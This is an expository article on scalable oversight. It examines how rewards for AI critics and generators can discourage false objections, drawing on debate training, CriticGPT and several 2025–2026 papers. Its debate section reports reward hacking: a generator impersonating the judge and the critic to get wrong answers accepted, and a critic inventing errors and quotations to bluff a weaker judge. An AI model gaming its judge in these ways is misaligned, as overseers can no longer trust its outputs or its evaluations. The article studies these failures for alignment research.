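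The proposal resembles an earlier one in Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar", which was to reward an informant for any information that changes your mind. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, eventually rejected Grace's idea because a liar who plans ahead could collect more money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Paying for changes in either direction would also let an informant move the judge from 0.62 to 0.42 and back, earning 0.40 even though the judge's opinion ends where it started.

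If falls in the score earn a reward and rises bring an equal penalty, the rewards and penalties add up to the overall change in the score, so neither trick earns extra. Market making rewards movement in either direction, so it relies on training the adversary to maximise only the reward for its current argument. An adversary trained this way should reveal everything useful at once.

### Leaving the middle unpaid

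Under the third repair, neither model earns a reward when the score falls in a middle band. Suppose the generator earns 1 for a score of at least 0.70 and the critic earns 1 for a score below 0.50. The spurious complaint that lowers the answer's score from 0.62 to 0.57 now changes neither reward. To earn its reward, the critic would have to lower the score by more than 0.12.

In effect, the band gives each role its own cut-off. The critic still has a reason to make false complaints about answers just above 0.50, but fewer sound answers lie there. In the set of 100, false complaints would win the critic the reward on 5 sound answers, compared with 7 under the single cut-off of 0.60. The generator loses nothing on those 5, because they already scored too low to earn a reward.

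The disadvantage is that the critic has less reason to report real flaws. Ten of the flawed answers would score between 0.70 and 0.90 without a critique. If the critic named their flaws, their scores would fall into the band, so the generator would lose its reward and the critic would earn nothing. If the critic stayed silent, the generator would earn the reward for all ten, compared with only five flawed answers under the single cut-off.

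Christiano's two-team proposal, published on Arbital as *Adversarial collaboration*, includes the idea of a result that leaves the critic unpaid. He imagines hiring employees who are much cleverer than their employer. Team A suggests an idea and tries to convince the employer that it is good, while team B tries to convince them that it isn't. Because team B is so clever, it may always find some fault in the idea, so Christiano requires it to find significant flaws. If it finds none, the employer should eventually accept the idea, even if a better one exists.

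Team B might also claim that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain, or resort to emotional appeals and threats. Christiano suggests calling the result a tie in such cases, so the employer doesn't use the idea but doesn't reward team B either. A tie separates the decision to accept the answer from the decision to reward the critic, which threshold routing combines. A doubtful objection can then still prevent a mistake without earning the critic a reward.

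Christiano's tie protects against bluffing by team B, but it also removes the reward for raising real flaws that are hard to explain. The half-point draw in the 2020 discussion of debate encouraged critics to raise those flaws. The choice between the two rules depends on which problem is more common, and neither discussion gives evidence about that.

The requirement that flaws be significant needs a working definition. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate a proof's overall argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. If critics were rewarded only for finding fatal errors, complaints about notation would go unrewarded as long as the judge applied the distinction correctly. GPT-5.5's wrong rejections suggest that even strong models often misapply it.

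Christiano also questions whether team A's reward should depend on its plan surviving criticism, as it does in threshold routing. If it does, the team has a reason to design plans whose problems team B can't explain. If the reward depends only on the plan sounding good at first, team A has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and the employer may have to reject many plans. Christiano prefers this second arrangement if it works, because a plan that survives criticism is more trustworthy if nobody designed it to do so.

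In other kinds of training, borderline cases are the ones worth rewarding. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) trains one model to write problems and another to solve them. The writer earns 1 only if some of the solver's answers match and some don't, so it learns to avoid problems that are too easy or too hard. The writer is supposed to find borderline problems, but a critic that seeks out borderline answers may do so only because it can push them across the threshold.

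### Requiring several checks to agree

Shao and colleagues used a rule with a similar middle category for the automatic labelling of proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. The critic writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof. Each analysis that reports a problem goes through $m$ meta-verifications, and counts as valid if a majority confirm the problem. The procedure then looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score:

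- If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
- If none of the analyses found a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
- In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

The labels then determine the critic's accuracy reward, so the critic receives none for a discarded proof. Suppose each proof gets eight analyses, two confirmed reports of a problem are enough to mark it down, and each analysis of a sound proof has a 2% chance of reporting a false problem that the meta-verifications confirm. If all low scores are treated alike and the errors are independent, the procedure would label 85% of sound proofs correctly, wrongly mark down 1% and discard 14%. If one confirmed report were enough, it would wrongly mark down 15%.

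Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgements, but give no figure for the agreement. Discarding uncertain proofs also leaves the training data with fewer of the difficult cases that a critic most needs for practice.

A stricter rule accepts a proof only if every check does. Kong and colleagues call this pessimistic verification and require eight passes out of eight, because a single check may miss a subtle error. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs and the errors were independent, the rule would reject

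$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

of them. Shao and colleagues went further in their search for contest proofs, which could stop early only when a proof had passed 64 checks. At the same error rate, fewer than 4% of sound proofs would pass. A search can afford that loss because it starts with 64 candidate proofs for each problem and keeps writing more. A reward based on the same rule would teach the generator that most of its sound proofs were failures.

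Kong and colleagues measured the effect of their rule on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training. The table follows the model that checks the proofs, which started as Intern-S2-Preview, through each stage of its development:

| Stage | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
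| More proofs marked by experts, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The fourth stage made the model stricter, even though no one changed a cut-off, because most of the new examples were flawed proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs corrected this. Requiring eight acceptances then caught more flawed proofs and lowered the score on sound ones by only 2 points.

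That small drop shows that the checks mostly rejected the same sound proofs every time. If their errors had been independent, a model that accepted 81.4% of sound proofs on each check would have accepted only 19% of them eight times in a row, rather than 79%. The sample is small, but chance can't explain a difference that large.

The checks also tended to miss the same flaws. If their errors had been independent, almost no flawed proof would have passed all eight checks, but 15% did. Repeating a check corrects for random mistakes but not for a blind spot that all the checks share, and a generator that learns to exploit such a blind spot can get a flawed proof past all eight.

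## When critics are paid for flaws that are not there

The first disputed question is whether developers can remove the incentive to make false objections without also discouraging true ones. A reward of 1 for each upheld objection does not remove it. In the example of 100 answers, the critic received 27 for objecting only to the 30 flawed ones and 41 for objecting to all of them.

Bug bounties create the same incentive outside training. Software projects pay outsiders who report security flaws and normally charge nothing for a mistaken report, so even a report that will probably be rejected is worth sending if a model can write it for almost nothing. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed their bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, which runs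 such programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because reviewers could not keep up with the volume.

### Fining rejected objections

The obvious remedy is to fine the critic an amount $c$ for each objection the judge rejects. Let $f$ be the share of false objections that the judge upholds. An objection to an answer the critic knows to be sound then earns, on average,

$$f - (1-f)\,c$$

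which is negative once $c$ exceeds $f/(1-f)$. In the example $f$ is 0.2, so the critic loses by faulting a sound answer if the fine is above 0.25.

The judge also rejects 10% of true objections, so the fine lowers an honest critic's average reward too. The last column of the table shows how likely a flaw must be before an unsure critic gains by objecting.

| Fine | Earned by objecting to the 30 flawed answers | Earned by objecting to all 100 | Chance of a flaw needed |
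|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 41 | Any |
| 0.25 | 26.25 | 26.25 | Above 0% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 11.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 24 | −18 | 43% |
| 2 | 21 | −77 | 67% |
| 9 | 0 | −490 | Never worthwhile |

The last column is calculated from $p$, the critic's estimate of the chance that the answer is flawed. The judge will uphold an objection with probability $0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$, or $0.2 + 0.7p$. Objecting has a positive expected reward when this probability is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With a fine of 1, the condition is $0.2 + 0.7p > 0.5$, so the critic stays silent unless $p$ is at least 43%. The same formula suggests that curl could have made the average report unprofitable by requiring a deposit of a little over 5% of the bounty, forfeited if the report was rejected.

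Any fine between 0.25 and 9 solves the problem for a critic that can always tell whether an answer is flawed. The critic described earlier can only sort the answers into two groups of 50, one with 20 flawed answers and the other with 10, so no fine removes its false objections without also removing true ones. At a fine of 0.5, it objects to every answer, and the judge upholds 27 true objections and 14 false ones. At 0.75, it objects only to the group with 20 flawed answers, and the judge upholds 18 true objections and 6 false ones. At 1, it makes no objections.

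If the critic had better judgement and could put 25 of the flawed answers into a group with only 5 sound ones, it would object only to that group at a fine of 0.75. The judge would then uphold an average of 22.5 true objections and 1 false one, compared with 18 true and 6 false for the rougher critic at the same fine.

For a fine to work, the critic must also be allowed to report no flaw. Suppose the critic must object every time, and training compares four critiques of one answer, of which the judge upholds one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 without a fine, and 1, −1, −1 and −1 with a fine of 1. In both cases the advantage is +1.73 for the upheld critique and −0.58 for each of the others, so the fine has no effect. It starts to matter only when some critiques in the group report no flaw and receive a reward of zero.

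The right penalty can also change during training. If the critic learns to write false objections that convince the judge half the time, the break-even penalty rises from 0.25 to 1. If false objections become as convincing as true ones, any penalty that deters false objections also deters true ones. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case close to this limit. More than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a particular vulnerability, but a single practical test showed that it did not exist. Validators and meta-verification address this problem by making false objections less likely to be upheld, while an unrewarded middle band ensures that the critic gains nothing from objections that do only slight damage.

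### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, used people's overall opinion of a critique instead of an explicit penalty for false claims. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains no errors but offers only two minor quibbles. The first is arguably more useful despite its false claim.

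The contractors who had planted a bug in a piece of code then compared several critiques of that code. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything severe, contained a nitpick or contained a fake problem, and then gave it an overall rating. They were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic, a GPT-4-family model, to score well on that reward model. The penalty for inventing a bug therefore depended on how heavily the contractors counted it in their overall ratings.

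The researchers tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had planted and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a reviewer had already caught. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by a person 63% of the time. On planted bugs, they did so more than 80% of the time, even though the contractors who planted them had used a critic to choose bugs that it sometimes missed. The human reviewers were experienced contractors, though not the best reviewers available, and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

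CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. One sample program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program checked only how the path began, which would let in a folder with a similar name. It also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for it to write to them.

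Across the models they tried, McAleese and colleagues found that those which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A critique with a longer list of problems is more likely to include both. To control this balance without retraining, they made the critic generate 28 partial and complete critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of problems listed}$$

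Raising $\lambda$ gives longer critiques that catch more real flaws but also invent more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a generator, because testing this would have meant repeating the data collection and training at each setting.

Training improved the critic on both sides of this trade-off relative to a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and computing power. Even without the search over critiques, CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims. The same critic was more accurate but less thorough than the full production version of ChatGPT.

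Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. At the same level of comprehensiveness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

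The researchers also tested CriticGPT on mostly sound answers, using ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time, so the critic was clearly finding things people had missed. But about three-quarters of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating, and the test doesn't show how many of those were invented and how many were real but minor, or how often reviewers accepted a false objection.

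### The same trade-off in newer reviewers

OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its Codex programming system, puts the cost of false alarms into a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the reviewer to raise findings that maximise

$$qS - V - (1-q)F$$

where $q$ is the chance that a finding is correct, $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. If a real finding saves 10 hours, any finding takes 1 hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another 3, then a finding is worth raising when it is at least 31% likely to be correct. Unlike a fine on rejected objections, the cost of checking applies to true findings as well, so the formula also discourages correct comments about trivial matters such as a typo in a private notebook.

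The researchers chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. They could still adjust this balance by changing the reviewer's instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

When a GPT-5 reviewer could search the whole codebase and run programs, instead of seeing only the proposed change, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which the better-informed critic made more true objections and fewer false ones than the rougher critic when both faced a fine of 0.75.

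In everyday use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only roughly indicates how many comments were right, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues use a different standard for the automatic checks that train the code generator, accepting false alarms to catch more mistakes. They keep the two kinds of checker separate, partly because a generator trained too hard against these checks may become overly cautious.

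Even without a reward, the way developers ask for a critique can also encourage false objections. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks and asked whether each program met its requirements. The models often rejected correct programs (the paper calls these errors false negatives). They misjudged programs more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. A critic that must explain and repair flaws may therefore start training already inclined to find them.

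### Remedies that don't rely on a fine

Several other remedies use different information to discourage false objections:

| Remedy | What developers need | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong verdict | An answer key | Overlooks invented flaws in answers that really are wrong |
| No reward unless the answer improves | An answer key and a revision | Leaves harmless false objections unpunished |
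| Sound answers as controls | Answers known to be sound | Someone has to confirm that they are sound |
| Forced objections, scored for calibration | Rulings on objections the critic chose not to make | Extra rulings, and no test on critics so far |

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, penalise what they call hallucinated critiques. Their method, SCOP, trains one model to solve a maths problem, criticise its solution and then write several corrections. If $m$ of the $n$ corrections are right, the critique earns

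$$\frac{m}{n} + h(c)$$

The second term is −1 if a simple rule classes the critique $c$ as hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The rule classes a critique as hallucinated if it finds fault with a correct solution, even if the corrections are right, or if it finds nothing wrong with an incorrect one. For example, if a critique objects to a correct solution and six of the eight corrections are still right, its reward is 0.75 − 1, or −0.25.

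The penalty applies whenever the verdict is wrong, so it is equivalent to an accuracy reward minus 1. The earlier calculation for Critique-RL, with the weight on verdicts set to 1, shows how it affects an unsure critic. If objecting corrects 40% of flawed answers and makes 20% of sound ones wrong, the critic should object when a flaw is at least 46% likely, compared with 33% without the penalty.

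The rule, like DeepSeekMath-V2's original reward, does not catch an invented error if the solution is wrong for some other reason. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic can reach the right yes-or-no verdict half the time by guessing, so many critiques with faulty reasoning earn the same reward as sound ones. In SCOP, the share of corrections that are right gives some protection, because an invented error is less likely to lead to a repair.

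The published tests don't show how much the penalty helps. Bao and colleagues compared three ranges for $h(c)$ but didn't test a version without it. Accuracy was highest when $h(c)$ ran from −1 to 1, lower when it ran from 0 to 1, and lowest when it ran from −1 to 0. The last two ranges differ only by a constant, which shouldn't matter as long as the model always writes a critique. Yet the gap between them was 0.7 to 1.4 points, about as large as the gain from doubling the range's width. Removing the critic's reward lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but that also removes the reward for good corrections.

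How often models spoiled correct answers is more direct evidence, and it is mixed. A model specialised in maths changed 3.0% of answers from right to wrong when trained with SCOP, compared with 3.9% to 5.6% when trained with four other methods. A general Qwen model changed 6.4% from right to wrong with SCOP, more than with any of the other methods (5.1% to 5.8%). Both models still had their highest final accuracy with SCOP, because they corrected more wrong answers.

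### Giving nothing for feedback that changes nothing

A milder approach is to give no reward for feedback that has no visible benefit. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to detect sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, such as "what a perfect day" above a photo of a traffic jam in the rain. The generator labels the post, the critic comments on its reasoning, and the generator tries again. The critic earns 1 if the label changes from wrong to right, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The zero is meant to keep the critic from learning to give generic or unnecessary feedback.

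With only two possible labels, this reward is the same as the change in the mark, which Xi and colleagues found too conservative for school maths. It penalises a false objection when the generator acts on it. When the generator ignores the objection and keeps the right label, the critic earns 0, just as it would for approving the answer. If none of the critiques of a correct answer makes the generator switch to the wrong label, they all earn 0, and training doesn't discourage the false ones.

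*ReCrit* (2026) instead gives 0.6 for a correct answer that stays correct, 1 for a repair, −1 for a spoiled answer and −0.1 for a wrong answer that stays wrong. These weights would raise the cut-off for objecting from 33% to 42% for a critic trained by comparing critiques of the same answer, assuming the same repair and spoiling rates as before. The critic would become more cautious, but a false objection that left the answer unchanged would still get the same reward as approval.

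ProCrit's critic also gives each draft a score of 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward for scoring correct drafts high and incorrect ones low. This discourages unfair scores, but nothing requires the written feedback to match the score, so the critic could give a correct draft a 2 and still list flaws that are not there.

Xu and colleagues report that removing the reward for useful changes lowered the F1 score for sarcasm detection from 83.1 to 82.6 on one test set and from 80.7 to 79.4 on another. They removed the whole reward, so the comparison can't show whether giving zero for ineffective feedback made any difference. On a third set, made up of unfamiliar posts from Reddit instead of Twitter, the generator's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% after the critic's feedback.

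### Sound answers as controls

Developers can also give the critic control answers, which they already know to be sound. Any objection to a control is false, so the reward doesn't depend on the judge. If half of the 70 sound answers in the example were controls, only 10% of false objections would succeed overall, and the break-even fine would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. A smaller fine is less likely to stop an unsure critic from objecting. The critic must not be able to recognise the controls, or it will learn to approve them and object to everything else.

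Finding controls that are known to be correct takes work. CriticGPT's training data included some code that contractors had not altered, but nobody had established that it was free of bugs. Raters agreed less often about critiques of this code than about critiques of code with a planted bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. SPC avoided this problem by testing its correct steps, and Kong and colleagues had to repair flawed proofs to get enough correct ones.

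Controls are just as important for measuring a critic. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested models on backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past market data. When given an open-ended request to audit the code, the reviewer found the problem in 35 of 48 flawed items but also raised 45 needless queries per 48 sound ones. In a comparison of four models, all caught most of the flawed items, but the number of sound items they flagged ranged from none, for DeepSeek and Gemini, to 38 of 48 for GPT-4o mini. A test with only flawed items would not have shown most of this difference.

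Better instructions can sometimes stop a critic from raising false objections without making it miss more real flaws, as they did for one model, DeepSeek. Given a narrower prompt, DeepSeek caught every flawed piece of code but also flagged 10 of the 48 sound pieces. Given a prompt that the paper calls "clean-aware", it still caught every flawed piece and flagged none of the sound ones. With only 48 sound pieces, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, and planted flaws of a few known types are probably easier to tell from sound code than natural mistakes are.

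### Testing the critic's silence

Controls catch a critic that objects too often, but not one that doesn't report real flaws. An untested proposal for a different problem, how to handle appeals by AI agents, suggests a way to check for both. An agent in training sometimes gets an impossible task, such as one that depends on a missing file, and may cheat because it has no other way to earn a reward. Under the proposal, the agent can appeal by submitting evidence that the task is faulty and its estimate of the probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate checker rules on the appeal, and the agent's reward for the appeal depends on how close its estimate was to the outcome.

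If the scheme were adapted to critics, an unsure critic could report a possible flaw with 30% confidence and lose little if the judge rejected it. But the Brier penalty alone would encourage silence, because a critic that honestly gives its objection a 60% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.24, while one that says nothing receives no penalty.

The proposal therefore makes the agent start appeals at random moments when it had not chosen to, and state their probability of success. If the probability is high, the agent should have appealed already, and it receives a penalty for not doing so. Understating the probability doesn't help, because it raises the expected Brier penalty. For an objection with a 90% chance of success, that penalty would be 0.73 if the agent said 10%, compared with 0.09 if it told the truth. The proposal also includes tasks known to be faulty, alongside the controls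 known to be sound, but keeps the random checks in case the agent learns to recognise the faulty tasks.

If the critic were forced to object, the judge would have to rule on claims that the critic would not otherwise have made. Forced objections would also train the critic to predict the judge's rulings, which may differ from the truth. If the judge usually accepted a certain kind of false objection, the critic would earn the best score by giving objections of that kind a high probability.

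## Whether a dishonest critic matters if the generator improves

Each way of discouraging false objections has drawbacks, and the second disputed question is whether developers who plan to keep only the generator need to accept them.

One side sees the critic only as a tool for training the generator. Developers discard it when training ends, so only the generator's final quality matters. The best argument for this view is that a generator can learn from an unfair critic as long as sound answers still do better than flawed ones on average. Making the critic fairer can also make it less useful. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 stopped the unsure critic from objecting, so every flawed answer went unchallenged.

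The other side wants critiques that people or models can rely on later. Generators still make mistakes after training, and Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues built their critics to help people find those mistakes. If a critic objects to all 100 answers in the example, 70 of its objections are to sound answers, and a reader learns nothing from the fact that it objected. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the original hope for debate was that both debaters would do best by telling the truth.

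Earlier experiments often measured success by how well the judge did. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Those debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a debate can be useful to a judge even when one side is arguing for something false, as long as the judge can tell which side that is.

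### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model acts as judge and supplies the reward. Their concern was reward hacking, which means that a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. They call the generator Alice and the critic Bob. One round works like this:

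1. Alice reads a competition-style maths question and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the question and the solution, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's reward is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

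The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. It could solve about 67% of the questions on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than Alice for most of the training.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, and they kept half the questions out of training. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge scored Alice without hearing from Bob, and with training directly on the correct answers.

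| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen questions | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

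In the baseline, Alice learned to write remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left on a pile after lunch. Alice answered 128, assuming that the last letter to arrive is always the first one typed after lunch. That letter might also have been typed already, or arrive later in the afternoon, and including those cases gives 704. Alice added approving comments after the solution in the names of Bob and the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

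With Bob present, Alice stopped using these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Simpler changes didn't help. Reward hacking was faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, and numbered steps led to a lower peak. In preliminary runs, a version that allowed draws and one with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The baseline figure comes from three training runs, the debate figure from four and the answer-key figure from only one. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training alone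 could delay reward hacking, so Bob may not have caused all of the delay.

### Why the researchers let Bob lie

Bob earns nothing for confirming a correct answer. The default instructions were for Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms sound solutions and mentions only important flaws. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Bob behaved the same way when instructed instead to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

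Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who both worked on the study, defend this in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Developers would deploy only Alice's first response, so "we mostly do not care about what precisely Bob is doing". They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The rules of the debate allow Bob to lie because they want Alice's solutions to face the strongest possible attack, which they expect to work better when there is a real flaw to point to.

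In one direct test of this view, the researchers told Bob to mislead the judge and Alice to give wrong answers. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice soon learned from the rewards to ignore her instruction and solve the problems. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted many of them. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than with an ordinary Bob, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

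### How a generator learns from false objections

The example of 100 answers shows how this is possible. As before, the judge upholds 90% of true objections and 20% of false ones, and an answer survives unless the judge upholds an objection to it. Let $u$ and $f$ be those two rates. If the critic objects to a share $h$ of the flawed answers and a share $k$ of the sound ones, the difference between the survival rates of sound and flawed answers is

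$$\Delta = (1 - kf) - (1 - hu) = hu - kf$$

| Critic | Sound answers that survive | Flawed answers that survive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to flawed answers | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| Objects to everything | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Unsure critic with a fine of 0.75 | 91% | 40% | 51 points |
| Objects to everything and wins half of its false objections | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Objects to everything and wins false objections as often as true ones | 10% | 10% | 0 |

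A critic that always objects reduces the gap between the generator's rewards for sound and flawed answers by 20 points, but sound answers still do far better. It also gives a clearer signal than the unsure critic, which passes more flawed answers under the fine.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a gap does to training by group comparison. In their simplified model, each answer is either good or bad and the reward is either 1 or 0. If $p$ is the share of flawed answers, it changes over time at the rate

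$$\dot{p} = -\eta\, \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive gap makes flawed answers rarer, a negative gap makes them more common, and a gap of zero leaves the generator to drift. Noise affects how fast the generator learns, but only a change of sign affects where it ends up. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and found the same turning point at zero.

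The ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ is the average difference in advantage between a sound answer and a flawed one. For the 100 answers, it is 2.0 with the honest critic and 1.4 with the critic that always objects, so learning starts about 30% slower with the latter. The slowdown grows later in training. The share of flawed answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the training time, if the judge never rejects a sound answer, but in proportion to $1/t$ if it rejects some. Cutting the remaining flaws to a tenth then takes ten times as long instead of about three times as long.

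Experiments with random errors suggest that a gap of 70 points is enough in practice. A perfect checker that reversed 15% of its verdicts at random would produce the same gap. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed test results while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to program. At each rate they tried up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of training with correct results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly 3 points at 20%. The score was 2 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

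In those runs, each error reversed the results for every program written for one problem. False objections affect individual answers, which seems to be worse. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results one program at a time, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed all the results for a problem together and 90.0% with no errors. Their experiments with controlled errors also left out persistent blind spots, which a critic or a generator could learn to exploit.

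### When false objections become too convincing

Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that Bob's critiques pointed out real mistakes but fell short of a skilled attorney's arguments. The critiques also included bold type, capital letters, and assertions that the judge must reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Some of Bob's objections were about supposed ambiguities in the questions, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but even one vote earned some reward.

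The standard judge could resist some of this. In one transcript, Alice correctly solved a geometric sequence problem, and Bob claimed that her solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. In another, Alice calculated a minimum at a point the variables could never reach. Bob explained this in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against Alice.

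With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. RLAC checks that a disputed claim appears in the text, which would have caught the invented quotations. Letting Alice reply, as researchers had proposed in 2020, made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. But Alice's replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations.

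The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques became much longer, and he won almost every question because the judge was biased towards longer text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Bob winning almost every time is a problem. If he wins 97% of the time, only three of the 100 answers survive. Even if all three are sound, only about 4% of sound answers survive, so the gap between the survival rates of sound and unsound answers is about 4 points. If the judge upholds false objections as often as true ones, there is no gap, and Alice gains nothing by being right.

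A gap of zero, though, should make accuracy drift rather than collapse. Accuracy may have collapsed because Bob's false objections became more convincing than its true ones, which would reverse the gap. Alice might also have found tricks that beat Bob more often than correct solutions did. The paper does not report how often the judge upheld each kind of objection in those runs, so neither explanation is confirmed.

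The generator can still improve despite a smaller rise in convincing false objections. In the example, the gap is still 40 points when the judge upholds half of the false objections. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment, also on maths questions, in which the generator became more accurate even though the critic was exploiting the judge with spurious critiques.

### What the word limit may hide

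The limit kept training stable, but the researchers worry that it also prevents Bob from explaining subtle errors. The judge could then miss flaws that a longer critique would have exposed.

Suppose that 10 of the 30 flawed answers contain a flaw that Bob can't explain in 150 words, so the judge upholds only 20% of objections to them. Those answers survive 80% of the time, as often as sound ones. The overall gap in survival rates between sound and flawed answers is still 47 points, which looks healthy, but training does nothing to discourage those flaws.

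If the judge upheld only 5% of those objections, answers with subtle flaws would survive 95% of the time, compared with 80% for sound answers, so training would favour the subtly flawed ones. With an honest critic, all the sound answers would survive, so no flawed answer could do better. A dishonest critic can therefore harm the generator even when the average gap is large, because its false objections lower the survival rate that a flawed answer has to beat.

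### Measurements that would settle the question

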